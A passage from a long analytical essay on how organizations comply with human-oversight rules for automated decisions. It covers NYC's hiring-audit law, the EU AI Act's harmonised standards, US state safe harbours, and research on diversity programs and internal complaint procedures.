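Lawyers have pointed out the exemption to their clients. Littler's *California's Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* suggests that employers consider changing their processes so the rules don't apply, and the National Law Review describes sufficient human involvement as a way to avoid "burdensome compliance activities". But Littler also sets out what the reviewer must know, examine and have authority to do, and Fisher Phillips warns in *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* that nominal review won't be enough. Legal 500 expects many organizations to discover that their current review falls short. This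 advice shows that the exemption is attractive, but not how many companies will claim it with a reviewer like Jonas.

The legal advantage of adding a human reviewer depends on what the law requires of a company without one. Under the GDPR, a reviewer can make an otherwise prohibited decision lawful. In the UK, where most solely automated decisions are now lawful, a reviewer only spares the organization from having to provide the safeguards. The UK reform therefore weakened the motive for appointing a nominal reviewer, but it did so partly by letting organizations make decisions without prior human review.

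### Why nobody can classify a missing audit in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test it every year for race and gender bias, to publish a summary of the results, and to notify applicants. The law does not require human oversight or ban tools with biased results. But whether it applies depends on the role that humans play in the hiring decision.

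Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including human judgment. Employers that make sure human managers play the predominant role can properly say that the law doesn't cover them, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*.

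Two employers could therefore buy identical software and only one of them need an audit. The first gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight and the résumé and interview 30 per cent each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30 per cent and the other two 35 per cent each, so it doesn't. Applicants can't see these weights. The employer may not know the real ones either, because a recruiter who sees the score while reading a résumé can't easily tell how much the score influenced her.

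In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were following the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and only 11 had posted both.

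The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law by failing to post an audit. Some may not have used automated tools. Others may have used one and concluded that it fell outside the definition, which the law leaves them to judge, with no formal way to challenge their answer. An employer might also have been unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or keeping a finished audit private because publication seemed risky. A few audits may have been online where the students couldn't find them. Some of these employers were complying and others were not, but the public can't tell which, a situation the study calls null compliance.

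Calculating a compliance rate requires knowing how many employers the law covered. Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in New York City, and 14 of those had posted an audit. If the law covered all 267, about 5 per cent were complying with the duty to publish. If it covered 28 of them, including the 14, the rate was 50 per cent, and if it covered only the 14, the rate was 100 per cent.

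In a follow-up survey, 23 of the 26 employers that answered said the law did not apply to them, and the researchers had no power to check. One employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. Several others had posted statements that they didn't rely solely on automated tools. That alone doesn't exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that is one of several criteria but counts for more than any other.

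The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent after applying. But a longer search also found few audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant tracking software, but much of that software may fall outside the law, so the number of companies that needed an audit is again unknown.

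Employers with bad results have a particular reason to decide they are exempt. The audits report an impact ratio, which compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and a rejected applicant could use it in a lawsuit. Only nine of the 386 ratios in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8. In a companion study, however, people in the auditing industry said that many tools fall below that level, and some auditors said clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. This suggests that the public sees mostly the favorable audits, although the researchers could not prove it.

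The New York study is strong evidence that outsiders can't measure compliance if employers classify themselves in private. It is much weaker evidence on whether employers appointed nominal reviewers to escape the law, because it doesn't report how many of the 23 gave human involvement as their reason and has no record of how they hired before 2023.

The city's enforcement did little to fill the gap. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department also relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city hotline about hiring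 tools never reached it. The department has since agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. An inspector would need methods like these to learn how much weight employers really give a score.

Lawmakers could make missing audits easier to interpret without rewriting the definition. They could require any employer that uses scoring software but considers itself exempt to publish a short statement of its reasons. An inspector who found an employer using such software with neither an audit nor a statement would then know it had broken the law. An employer could still publish a false statement, but the inspector could check the reasons it gave.

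### Exact rules or open standards

Some commenters on California's draft regulations warned that businesses had avoided New York's Local Law 144 by adding minimal human involvement and would do the same in California, as the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* records. Others asked for a definition requiring the reviewer to have "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The agency declined, replying that the definition was already a clear "performance-based standard" because a reviewer who has to analyze the output must devote the necessary time and resources to doing so. It also stated that a business can't exempt itself from the rules by certification while using technology that they cover.

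Legislators have good reasons to leave the standard open. Thirty seconds is enough to check whether an applicant for a driving job has a licence, but not to judge ten years of work history. If a rule required six minutes for every case, most of that time would be wasted when checking a licence, and a recruiter reviewing a work history could comply by keeping the file open for six minutes without reading it. Open wording can also cover kinds of software that did not exist when legislators wrote the law. Regulators can later make the wording more specific through guidance, as the European Commission plans to do for the AI Act.

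The main objection is that organizations have to act before the guidance arrives. The UK's new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, and the country's data protection regulator opened a consultation on its updated guidance on 31 March, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organizations therefore had to decide what "meaningful" required nearly eight weeks before they could comment on the regulator's updated view, let alone rely on it. They had older guidance on Article 22 to work from, but they still had to choose caseloads, write instructions and train staff. If the regulator later demands more, they will have to pay to change something they already regard as compliant. Edelman's theory describes this situation, in which organizations work out for themselves what compliance means before the regulator has settled it.

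California offers some early evidence against the theory. Businesses asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to accept an organization's own protocol on what information a decision requires, which would have let companies define much of the reviewer's task. They also asked it to narrow "relevant" information to "necessary" information. The agency rejected both requests, although it had already given businesses a narrower scope. But its statement about time and resources is in its replies to comments, not in the definition. A company that allows 30 seconds per applicant can still argue that its recruiters "review and analyze" the output, and the agency would have to show that nobody can do so in that time.

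## How compliance professionals, vendors and standards bodies turn duties into procedures

The manager who must choose between 30 seconds and six minutes per applicant probably won't read the regulations. She will get a law firm's memo, a training course, a vendor's template or a technical standard, whose writers have already decided what "review and analyze" means in practice. Somebody has to do this work before a company can comply with an open-ended law, but some requirements lose more of their substance in the process than others. A compliance team can turn "training" into a course with an attendance list within a week, but to give Jonas "authority", the bank would have to let him grant loans that its software would refuse.

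### An inflated threat and a wider goal in employment law

American employers have traditionally been free to dismiss most workers without giving a reason. From the late 1970s, courts in many states began to allow exceptions, for example when an employee handbook had promised fair treatment. In *Professional Construction of Law* (1992), Lauren Edelman, Steven Abraham and Howard Erlanger compared the courts' record on the resulting wrongful-discharge suits with what employers read about them in personnel and law journals. They found that the journals greatly overstated the threat.

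Employers act on the risk they hear about. A company might reject a complaint procedure that would cost $40,000 a year and save an expected $20,000. If its lawyer triples the estimated chances of losing a suit, both with and without the procedure, the expected saving rises to $60,000 and the company would adopt it. The professionals who exaggerated the threat may have been sincere, since a lawyer who mostly meets companies in trouble can easily overestimate how common trouble is.

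A warning about lawsuits gets an executive's attention but doesn't tell her what the company should achieve. *Diversity Rhetoric and the Managerialization of Law* (2001), by Edelman, Sally Riggs Fuller and Iona Mara-Drita, examined the goals that management writers proposed. According to Waldman's summary, the writers treated differences in location, rank, dress, communication style and attitude as equal in importance to race and gender. By that measure, a company could become more diverse by transferring staff between offices, without changing its mix of race or gender. The writers also defended diversity as good for profits, which may have persuaded some executives who would have ignored an argument about injustice. Because the study covers only what managers read, it can't show whom they hired.

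### What privacy professionals told Waldman

Waldman looked for the same changes in privacy law. The research included twenty months of interviews with privacy officers, lawyers and engineers, as well as industry conferences, webinars and demonstrations of compliance software.

The GDPR requires companies to consider the risks that their use of data creates for people. Waldman interviewed a small group of lawyers and privacy professionals, all of whom knew this, but a deputy general counsel in the group had seen many privacy programs that dealt mainly with risks to the company, such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. If a shopping app wanted to store its users' location history, for example, a team worried about users would ask what a stalker could do with it, while a team worried about the company would ask whether the privacy notice mentions location. The second team may still protect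 users, because data the company never collects can't leak, but it can also stop work once the notice is in order.

Eleven of 13 compliance professionals agreed with an executive who told Waldman, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". This practice had some official encouragement, since the GDPR requires certain records and the UK regulator's guide advised companies that documentation would help them show that they complied with other parts of the law.

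Software vendors sold this approach as a packaged product. Nymity offered an automated privacy program with ready-made policies and procedures, and AuraPortal called its product "GDPR Accelerator". In the demonstrations Waldman saw, vendors focused on making audit preparation cheaper and faster. Some products covered health privacy, federal information security and the GDPR on a single platform. This saves money for a company subject to all three laws, but a procedure general enough to fit every law may do little for the purpose of any one of them.

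Many of the engineers Waldman interviewed made privacy decisions case by case and put speed and efficiency first. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that privacy had "checked the boxes", so the team could go ahead. Three interviewees sensed that the privacy staff, whose job included auditing new designs, didn't really want to get in the way.

Waldman's interviews are good evidence of how some professionals understood their work, but much weaker evidence of how common that understanding was. Waldman met many interviewees at conferences and found others through earlier interviewees, although recruiting at engineering events and through mailing lists widened the group. The interviews also can't show whether users fared worse at companies with more checklists. Waldman also reports that many privacy professionals fight hard for users inside their companies.

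### The case for leaving privacy officers some room

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion. In the American part of their research, they interviewed nine chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. These officers treated legal rules as a minimum. As Waldman recounts, some described themselves as stewards of other people's data and saw their main task as keeping the trust of customers and employees.

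In *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan later compared companies in five countries. They found the strongest privacy management in Germany and the United States, where the law was less specific. Companies in France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, tended toward formal compliance. These findings suggest that ambiguous laws don't always lead to empty procedures.

The researchers disagree partly because they interviewed different people. The nine admired leaders probably had more influence than the average privacy officer, and they were describing their own work. The engineers Waldman interviewed worked further down the same kind of organization and may never have heard a privacy officer's ideas. Both sets of interviews could be accurate, since a company can have a sincere privacy officer and a product team that just waits for formal sign-off.

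Bamberger and Mulligan's explanation matters more for AI oversight than their sample does. They credited American privacy practice partly to an active regulator and to state laws that made companies disclose data breaches. A privacy officer who warned of a breach could point to news reports of breaches at competitors. When Jonas confirms a mistaken refusal, nobody discloses the mistake, and the applicant usually assumes that the bank was right. An ambitious oversight officer would therefore have the same freedom as those privacy officers but would find it much harder to alarm the board.

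Waldman's later article *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* adds habit to the explanation. People who regularly complete privacy assessments come to think that privacy law consists of filling in documents, and legislators can pick up the same idea. The article counts 11 comprehensive privacy proposals in Congress and 39 bills in 28 states over about four years, most of which combined individual rights with internal compliance procedures. Legislators may have copied the GDPR, so the similarity among the bills doesn't prove that habit was the cause. But an organization that already runs its privacy program through documents will probably assign human oversight to the same people, who will reuse their privacy templates.

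### The first checklists for AI oversight

That transfer has started. The IAPP, the association whose conferences Waldman attended, has offered a certificate in AI governance since 2024, which candidates earn by passing a multiple-choice exam. The exam can show that somebody knows the AI Act, but it wasn't designed to test whether a loan reviewer can spot a debt that belongs to somebody else. A bank that treated it as proof of competence under Article 26 would be misusing it. OneTrust and other sellers of privacy compliance software have also added products for AI governance.

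Saxton (2026), in *EU AI Act*, breaks the Act into 31 items and matches them to a list of controls, the measures an organization adopts. The controls meet 17 items directly and 13 partly, and one is out of scope. Saxton drafted the comparison with AI assistance on 9 November 2026 and reviewed it the next day. For AI literacy, the matching control calls for a basic level of training for all staff "with completion recorded", which is easier to count than literacy itself. Yet Saxton describes the duty as making sure that staff are sufficiently literate, which is stricter than Article 4 has been since July, so a checklist can preserve a stricter version of a law after legislators have relaxed it.

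Other advisers focus on evidence. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, a German consultancy's article on standards for managing AI, explains which kinds of evidence now count in connection with the AI Act. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, tells companies that regulators now want to know who can produce evidence of compliance on request. This advice is sensible, but Jonas's bank could largely meet it already, because it can produce a policy, a certificate and a signature for every refusal.

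McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, wants the human to have a real job and says oversight costs a little at first and saves much more later. That may hold where an AI mistake is expensive for the company, but it doesn't automatically hold at a loan desk, as some invented prices show. Reviewing 1,000 refusals takes Petra about 333 hours, which costs €16,667 at €50 an hour. Jonas needs about 17 hours, costing €833. Petra grants 40 good loans that Jonas would have refused, along with 10 bad ones. If a good loan earns the bank €400 and a bad one loses €1,500, her decisions bring in €1,000 more than his, but her extra time costs almost €16,000.

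On these figures, a manager who accepted oversight because it saves money would replace Petra with Jonas. The 40 borrowers don't change the calculation, because most of the harm a refusal does them never appears in the bank's accounts. The business case supports the duty only as far as fulfilling it benefits the bank financially. This is managerialization, even though the manager isn't hostile to the law.

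The theory predicted that professionals would say more about fines and records than about finding wrong decisions. These examples somewhat support that prediction, although the lawyers who warned clients that California would not accept nominal review are evidence against it. The examples come from only a handful of publications, and a fair test would need a large sample of memos and courses.

### When paperwork costs almost nothing

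Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, argues that AI will soon bring the cost of complying with most regulations close to zero. Much compliance work consists of reading rules, summarizing documents, assessing risks and writing reports, all of which language models do well. Ohm goes through the AI Act and concludes that software can at least partly automate each of its supposedly burdensome obligations, from technical documentation to training videos for staff. He also cites reports that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments.

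The argument depends on a narrow definition of compliance cost. Ohm counts paperwork and the office work behind it, including work that used to need human judgment, but leaves out any change in behavior or design that a law requires. He also accepts that software can't fully automate compliance with rules that require people to interact, such as review by an oversight committee. The appointment letter and policy in Jonas's file are therefore becoming almost free to produce, while Petra's twenty minutes cost as much as before. An organization that wants to look compliant as cheaply as possible now has more reason to produce documents instead of paying for people's time.

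Documents that take little effort to produce are also weaker evidence. Suppose that 50 of 100 banks review refusals carefully. When staff have to write a reasoned note on each case by hand, 45 of the careful banks do so, as do 10 of the other 50. An inspector who finds such notes can be 82 per cent confident that the bank is careful, because 45 of the 55 banks with notes are. Once software writes the notes, all 100 banks have them, so finding them leaves the inspector 50 per cent confident, the same as before she looked.

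This weakens a kind of evidence that would have counted against the theory of symbolic compliance. A company that defended its decisions with detailed case notes would have seemed to take review seriously. Now the inspector also has to find out who wrote the notes, and whether they were written before or after the decision. Automatic logs of which documents Jonas opened are a little harder to produce for show, although he can open a file without reading it.

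Ohm argues that nearly free compliance would favor stricter regulation, because companies could no longer object to a rule on the grounds of paperwork. The Future of Life Institute notes that the 2026 amendments to the AI Act simplified documentation for small and medium-sized companies. If Ohm is right, that relief will be worth less each year. An authority could instead require work that used to be laborious, such as comparing each recommendation with the final decision, which software could do from the logs.

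### How a private committee's text gains legal force

Providers of AI systems will have a more authoritative source than a consultant's checklist. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European Commission has requested and then accepted for use with an EU law. The European Commission outlined the procedure in its reply to an inquiry into AI standards. In practice it runs like this:

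1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three recognized European standards organizations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. It made its first request on AI in 2023, before the Act was final.
2. A committee of experts drafts the text. For the AI Act this is JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC.
3. National standards bodies invite comments on the draft and vote on it, a stage known as the enquiry. The committee revises the draft, and a second vote normally follows.
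4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, which at this point is a voluntary document.
5. The Commission assesses it. If the assessment is positive, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The reference creates a presumption of conformity. Under Article 40 of the Act, as the European Commission explains in a later version of its request, a high-risk system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. Without such a standard, the provider of Jonas's software has to explain why its screen lets people oversee the system "effectively". If there is one, the provider can point to it, and an authority that disagrees has to explain what is wrong. The provider may still show conformity in another way, but few companies will do so because it is harder to argue.

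Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law around a soft interior of technical standards. The European standards organizations are private bodies, although EU law governs them. Kaminski and Selbst argue that the Act gives individuals no right of redress, which makes the role of the EU's courts less clear than in data protection. If few disputes about Article 14 reach a judge, the technical standard may remain the most detailed account of what the article means.

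This leads to deference more directly than the process Edelman described, because the law requires authorities in advance to trust a text that a private committee wrote. But the Commission sets the committee's task and checks the result, whereas American employers could rely on a grievance procedure without any official having to approve it first. How far industry defines oversight will depend on who sits on the committee and how critically the Commission reviews its work.

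### Who writes the standards

In July 2025 a non-governmental organization complained that the Commission had not made CEN and CENELEC publish who sits on JTC 21 and whose interests they represent. It also said that meeting minutes were not public and that big technology companies dominated the committee, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman closed the case without finding maladministration by the Commission, which had taken concrete steps on the matter. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported a request for the Commission to do more to open up the standard-setting process.

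The decision concerned the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't establish whether large companies dominate the drafting. Other groups do take part. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organization ANEC reports that its experts contributed to that standard from the beginning. European trade unions also follow the committee. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes two decisions that the board above the committee took in autumn 2025 to support the committee's work. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC also announced that AI drafts could skip the second vote after a successful enquiry. This saves months but removes a chance for national bodies to reject a revised text.

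### Where the human oversight standard stands

The first standard written for the AI Act, EN 18286, sets requirements for AI providers' quality management systems (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC had published it by the end of July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. ANEC praises the standard for translating legal requirements into practical, verifiable processes, and says that it addresses human oversight among other subjects. An auditor can verify that a provider held a design review on oversight. But the provider may follow that process faithfully and still ship a screen on which tired reviewers miss the important figure, which would be a gap between means and ends.

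Human oversight has its own standard, EN 18229-3, which is still a draft. The committee first planned a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight, and a comment period on it closed in November 2024, according to ISS, Serbia's standards institute. By March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) listed a separate part for transparency and human oversight. Logging went to national bodies on its own in May, as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows. Human oversight then got its own part, and DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026, with comments open until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

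The committee now has to deal with the comments, and the Commission has to assess the finished text, before the duties for stand-alone systems begin on 2 December 2027. Until both steps are complete, no provider can use this standard to claim a presumption of conformity with Article 14.

It is still unclear whether the standard will require documents or measured performance. In the public abstract, DIN promises "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" for human oversight and mentions neither an error rate nor a test with users. But a two-sentence abstract would be unlikely to include such details, and the committee can change the draft before publication. The full draft costs at least €105.20. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, but a draft is not yet a harmonised standard.

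At the loan desk, a documentary clause might require the provider to describe how a reviewer can override the score. The maker of Jonas's software could do this in an afternoon, since the override button already exists. A performance clause might require the provider to give trained users a set of cases with known errors and report how many they corrected and how long they took. Standards writers reasonably object that the result depends partly on the customer, since a screen that works well when reviewers have twenty minutes per case may be useless when they have one. But the provider could report results for several review times, so buyers would learn how much time the product needs.

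The presumption also doesn't cover Jonas's working conditions. It applies to Articles 9 to 15, which govern the system, while his caseload and powers fall under the bank's duties in Article 26. The draft, too, is mainly for organizations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The bank therefore can't defend a one-minute review by showing that it bought a compliant product, although its lawyers may well argue otherwise. A strong standard could still help Jonas indirectly if it led providers to state a tested minimum review time in their instructions for use, which Article 26 would oblige the bank to follow.

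### Safe harbours in American state laws

Some American states have written a comparable advantage, called a safe harbour, into their AI laws. It protects a company from liability, or makes liability harder to prove, if the company has taken certain steps. Some of these steps are much easier than others to satisfy on paper.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, contained two such rules. It required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and presumed that a deployer had done so if it followed the Act's procedures, including a risk management program, impact assessments and notices. It also gave a defense to any company that found and cured a violation while following a recognized framework for managing AI risk. Legislators have since revisited the Act, so the 2024 text is more useful as an example of how such rules can be written than as a guide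 to current duties.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, presumes that a company used reasonable care, even if it carried out no particular procedures, unless the state proves otherwise. It also protects a company that discovers its own violation, for instance through feedback or testing. Discovery through an internal review qualifies only if the company also substantially complies with a recognized framework.

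| Rule | What the company must show | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of conformity | Its system follows a harmonised standard | Authorities presume that the system meets the requirements covered |
| Colorado's presumption, 2024 text | It carried out the procedures in the Act | The state has to prove a lack of reasonable care |
| Colorado's defense, 2024 text | It found and cured the violation and follows a recognized framework | A defense against liability |
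| Texas's presumption | Nothing, because the presumption is automatic | The state has to prove a lack of reasonable care |
| Texas's defense | It discovered the violation in one of the listed ways | Protection from liability for that violation |

A company could get Colorado's presumption by keeping complete files, even if nobody had ever caught an error, and it gets the Texas presumption without any files. The defenses in both states reward a company for finding something wrong, which gives it a reason to look. Jonas's desk has never reversed a refusal, so it would have no discovery to show a Texas court. But the Texas ban on discrimination by AI covers only intentional discrimination, so a bank that merely overlooked its software's mistakes would seldom need the presumption or the defense.

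## What compliance structures achieved in employment and privacy

A company may earn a legal presumption by keeping complete files, but the people the law protects benefit only if their situation changes. The best evidence on whether it does comes from employment. In the decades studied, American private employers with more than 100 workers had to report to the government each year how many men and women of each racial group they employed in each broad type of job. Researchers could therefore compare the structures a company set up with the race and sex of its later managers.

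### How the structures spread after 1964

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly recount in *Best Practices or Best Guesses* (2006) that big military contractors created the first equal-opportunity positions after President Kennedy's 1961 order on affirmative action. Other employers followed after the Civil Rights Act passed. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman used a nationwide survey of 346 organizations to model when employers set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules. She attributed the spread of these offices and rules to weak enforcement and the law's ambiguity, according to *Organizations and Law* (2024), an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations on her work.

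Diversity training spread later. In the 1980s, when the Reagan administration was trying to dismantle affirmative action rules, trainers began to sell it as good for business, and corporate lawyers recommended it as legal protection. By 2005, 65 per cent of large firms offered it, according to *Why Doesn't Diversity Training Work* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2018).

For a long time almost nobody checked whether any of these structures left employees better off.

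### Three decades of headcounts at 708 workplaces

Kalev and colleagues did check, using a random sample of private workplaces from government records. They interviewed managers, mostly from human resources, at 833 of them, and asked whether and in which years the workplace had used each of seven diversity programs. After dropping incomplete cases, they had 708 workplaces, with a median of 25 years of headcounts each, between 1971 and 2002.

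They then compared each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a program, and removed changes that affected all workplaces in the same year. Suppose white women hold 20 per cent of the management jobs at an insurer when it sets up a diversity committee, and 26 per cent afterward. At similar insurers without a committee, their share rises from 20 to 24 per cent over the same years. The method would attribute roughly 2 points of the 6-point rise to the committee. If the insurer had always favored diversity, that would not inflate the estimate, because its preference was the same before the committee existed. They also adjusted for things that changed over time, including lawsuits, recruitment programs and the local labor market.

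Three of the seven programs give somebody responsibility for progress:

- An affirmative action plan is a yearly written review of the workforce with goals and a timetable, usually with an officer in charge.
- Diversity staff work on the subject full time.
- A diversity committee brings together people from different departments. At the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche, for example, a task force set up groups to analyze the gap between men and women, recommend remedies and track the results.

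Two other programs, training and diversity evaluations, are meant to reduce managers' bias. The evaluations make a manager's record on diversity part of his or her performance review. The last two programs, mentoring and networking, are meant to give women and minorities the contacts and advice that white men more often get informally.

The results are changes in odds. If 20 of 100 managers are white women, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A 19 per cent rise takes the odds to about 0.30, or about 23 managers in 100.

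| Program | Workplaces with it in 2002 | White women in management | Black women in management | Black men in management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | 19% | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 11% | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | 63% | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Mentoring | 11% | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |
| Networking | 19% | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
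| Diversity evaluations of managers | 19% | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Diversity training | 39% | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |

Committees and full-time staff were the only programs followed by gains for all three groups. Training did worst, even though 70 per cent of the workplaces that trained their managers made attendance mandatory and nearly all used live instructors.

These findings suggest that not every compliance structure is empty. Employers adopted committees and training under the same vague law, and probably with similar motives, but the two had different effects on who became managers. An inspector who recorded only that a company had "a diversity program" would have missed this difference.

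The gains were small in absolute terms. At a company with 500 managers and an average initial share of each group, a new committee would raise the number of Black women managers from 7 to 9 and the number of white women managers from 115 to 131.

### How far to trust the result

No researcher assigned these programs at random, so something else could have produced both the committee and the promotions. For example, a new chief executive who cared about diversity might appoint a committee and also promote more women, even if the committee had no effect. Kalev and colleagues tested for this by adding a marker for an unobserved event, such as a threatened lawsuit, two or three years before each adoption, and the results barely changed. They also analyzed adopters alone, in case companies that never adopted a program were different, and found similar results. Both checks could still miss the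 effect of an executive who arrived and appointed the committee in the same year.

The result for affirmative action plans is less certain than the one for committees. When the researchers accounted for each year's figures depending on the previous year's, the effect of plans on white managers became only marginally significant. Earlier studies also disagreed about plans. One found that California state agencies with affirmative action programs desegregated jobs more slowly than agencies without them, perhaps because the agencies with programs had already made the easier changes.

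In earlier work, Edelman and Stephen Petterson found that equal-opportunity departments did not increase diversity on their own, but expanded recruitment programs, which did. Kalev and colleagues, however, still found that full-time staff had an effect after separating out recruitment. In either case, the staff seem to have mattered because of what they got the company to do.

The headcounts also measure only part of what the law was meant to achieve. They group nearly all managers together, so they can't show whether women and Black employees rose above the lowest levels of management. They also wouldn't reveal whether a company that promoted more women still paid them less than men in the same jobs.

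### The same training with and without somebody in charge

Kalev and colleagues also found that training, evaluations, networking and mentoring each worked somewhat better for at least one group in workplaces that had a plan, a committee or diversity staff. For example, training was followed by more white women in management only where someone was responsible for diversity.

The contrast was sharper between federal contractors and other employers. Under rules that President Trump revoked in 2025, contractors had to write affirmative action plans and could face a government inspection. After training, the odds at contractors rose by 11 per cent for white women and 9 per cent for Black men. At other employers, the odds after training fell by 9 per cent for white women and 11 per cent for Black women.

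The researchers think the difference arose because contractors usually put a person or office in charge of compliance. Fear of inspection could also explain it, since a manager who expects the government to examine the numbers may listen more carefully in class. The two explanations are hard to separate because the same rules led contractors to put someone in charge and gave them reason to fear inspection.

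Compliance reviews, in which officials examined a contractor's affirmative action efforts, increased diversity among managers, but signing a government contract did not itself do so. After a review, the odds of being a manager rose by about 8 per cent for both white women and Black men. Only 32 per cent of the contractors were ever reviewed. Discrimination lawsuits were followed by gains for all three groups, the largest being 15 per cent for white women.

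In a follow-up paper, *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, Kalev and Dobbin (2006) compared the effects of compliance reviews and lawsuits over time and concluded that reviews seem to bring more lasting change. That is plausible, since a company can pay a settlement without changing how it hires and promotes, while a review examines those practices.

Dobbin and Kalev later pointed to hundreds of studies, dating back to the 1930s, that suggest anti-bias training doesn't reduce bias, alter behavior or change the workplace. The better results among contractors are therefore an exception that needs explaining, and a fairly weak reason to buy more courses.

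### What happened to complaints inside companies

Headcounts don't measure what happens to an employee who uses a company's complaint procedure. For *Employers' Handling of Discrimination Complaints* (1991), Edelman, Erlanger and Lande interviewed the people who handled discrimination complaints at ten large employers in the American Midwest, including a bank, two hospitals and a bottling company. Each interview lasted about two hours, and each handler had dealt with at least five complaints for that employer.

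Nine of the ten said that avoiding lawsuits was a major reason for having the procedure, and all ten described attention to equal opportunity as good management. None applied the legal tests for discrimination when deciding a case. They asked whether the employee had been treated fairly, which most took to mean consistent rules, a chance to be heard and an impartial hearing.

This wider question let them find problems that a court would ignore, but it also let them attribute complaints to causes other than discrimination. In one case of alleged sexual harassment, the handler decided that harassment "had nothing to do with it" because the man was putting down everybody in the group. The company brought in a psychologist to help the group work as a team. In another case, a disabled employee had asked for an adjustment at work and got no timely answer. The handler concluded that management had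 assigned work badly across the whole area and that this employee was just an extreme example.

Both conclusions may have been right, since supervisors can be rude to everyone and some complaints do come from a clash of personalities. But the remedy depends on the cause identified. A typical response to a personality clash was to move the employee so that the two people no longer had contact, usually without blaming or disciplining anyone.

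Suppose three women in different departments complain about the same manager over four years. Each complaint handler treats the problem as a personality clash and arranges a transfer. All three women get away from him, perhaps within two weeks, and may be satisfied. But nobody has recorded a finding of discrimination, so the fourth woman to work for him has no warning, and her lawyer has no earlier decision to cite.

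Eight of the ten employers kept complaints confidential, which makes the pattern harder to see. One of them dismissed a man for sexual harassment but, to protect his privacy, told his colleagues only that he no longer worked there. Discipline was sometimes rare. One complaint handler counted 90 cases, of which five led to discipline and two to dismissal, but at another employer three cases in ten ended in dismissal.

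Employees did not have very good alternatives to these procedures. In a 1970s survey, only 29 per cent of people who said they had faced discrimination at work had done anything about it. Employees who took their cases to federal court between 1978 and 1985 won 21 per cent of them. An internal procedure cost the employee nothing and usually finished within weeks. It could provide a remedy even if nobody had broken the law, but none of the ten employers ever awarded money.

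Edelman and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was small and not random, that the handlers were describing their own work, and that they had no independent way to tell how often a handler had relabeled real discrimination. In the published version, *Internal Dispute Resolution* (1993), they allowed that absorbing civil rights law into ordinary management may extend the law's reach, although it may also weaken employees' rights.

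Dobbin has since judged grievance procedures more harshly. He reports that the share of minority men and women in management falls significantly after employers create them, and that managers accused of discrimination rarely face any sanction. The decline is the opposite of what a working procedure should produce, though it doesn't prove harm by itself, because an employer with a growing discrimination problem may be more likely to create a procedure.

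### Google's 2012 privacy assessment

Privacy law has no equivalent of the yearly headcount. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American privacy regulator, often requires companies that settle with it to hire an outside assessor. In 2011 it settled with Google over Buzz, a social network launched inside Gmail. Google agreed to run a comprehensive privacy program and to have an independent professional assess it every two years for twenty years.

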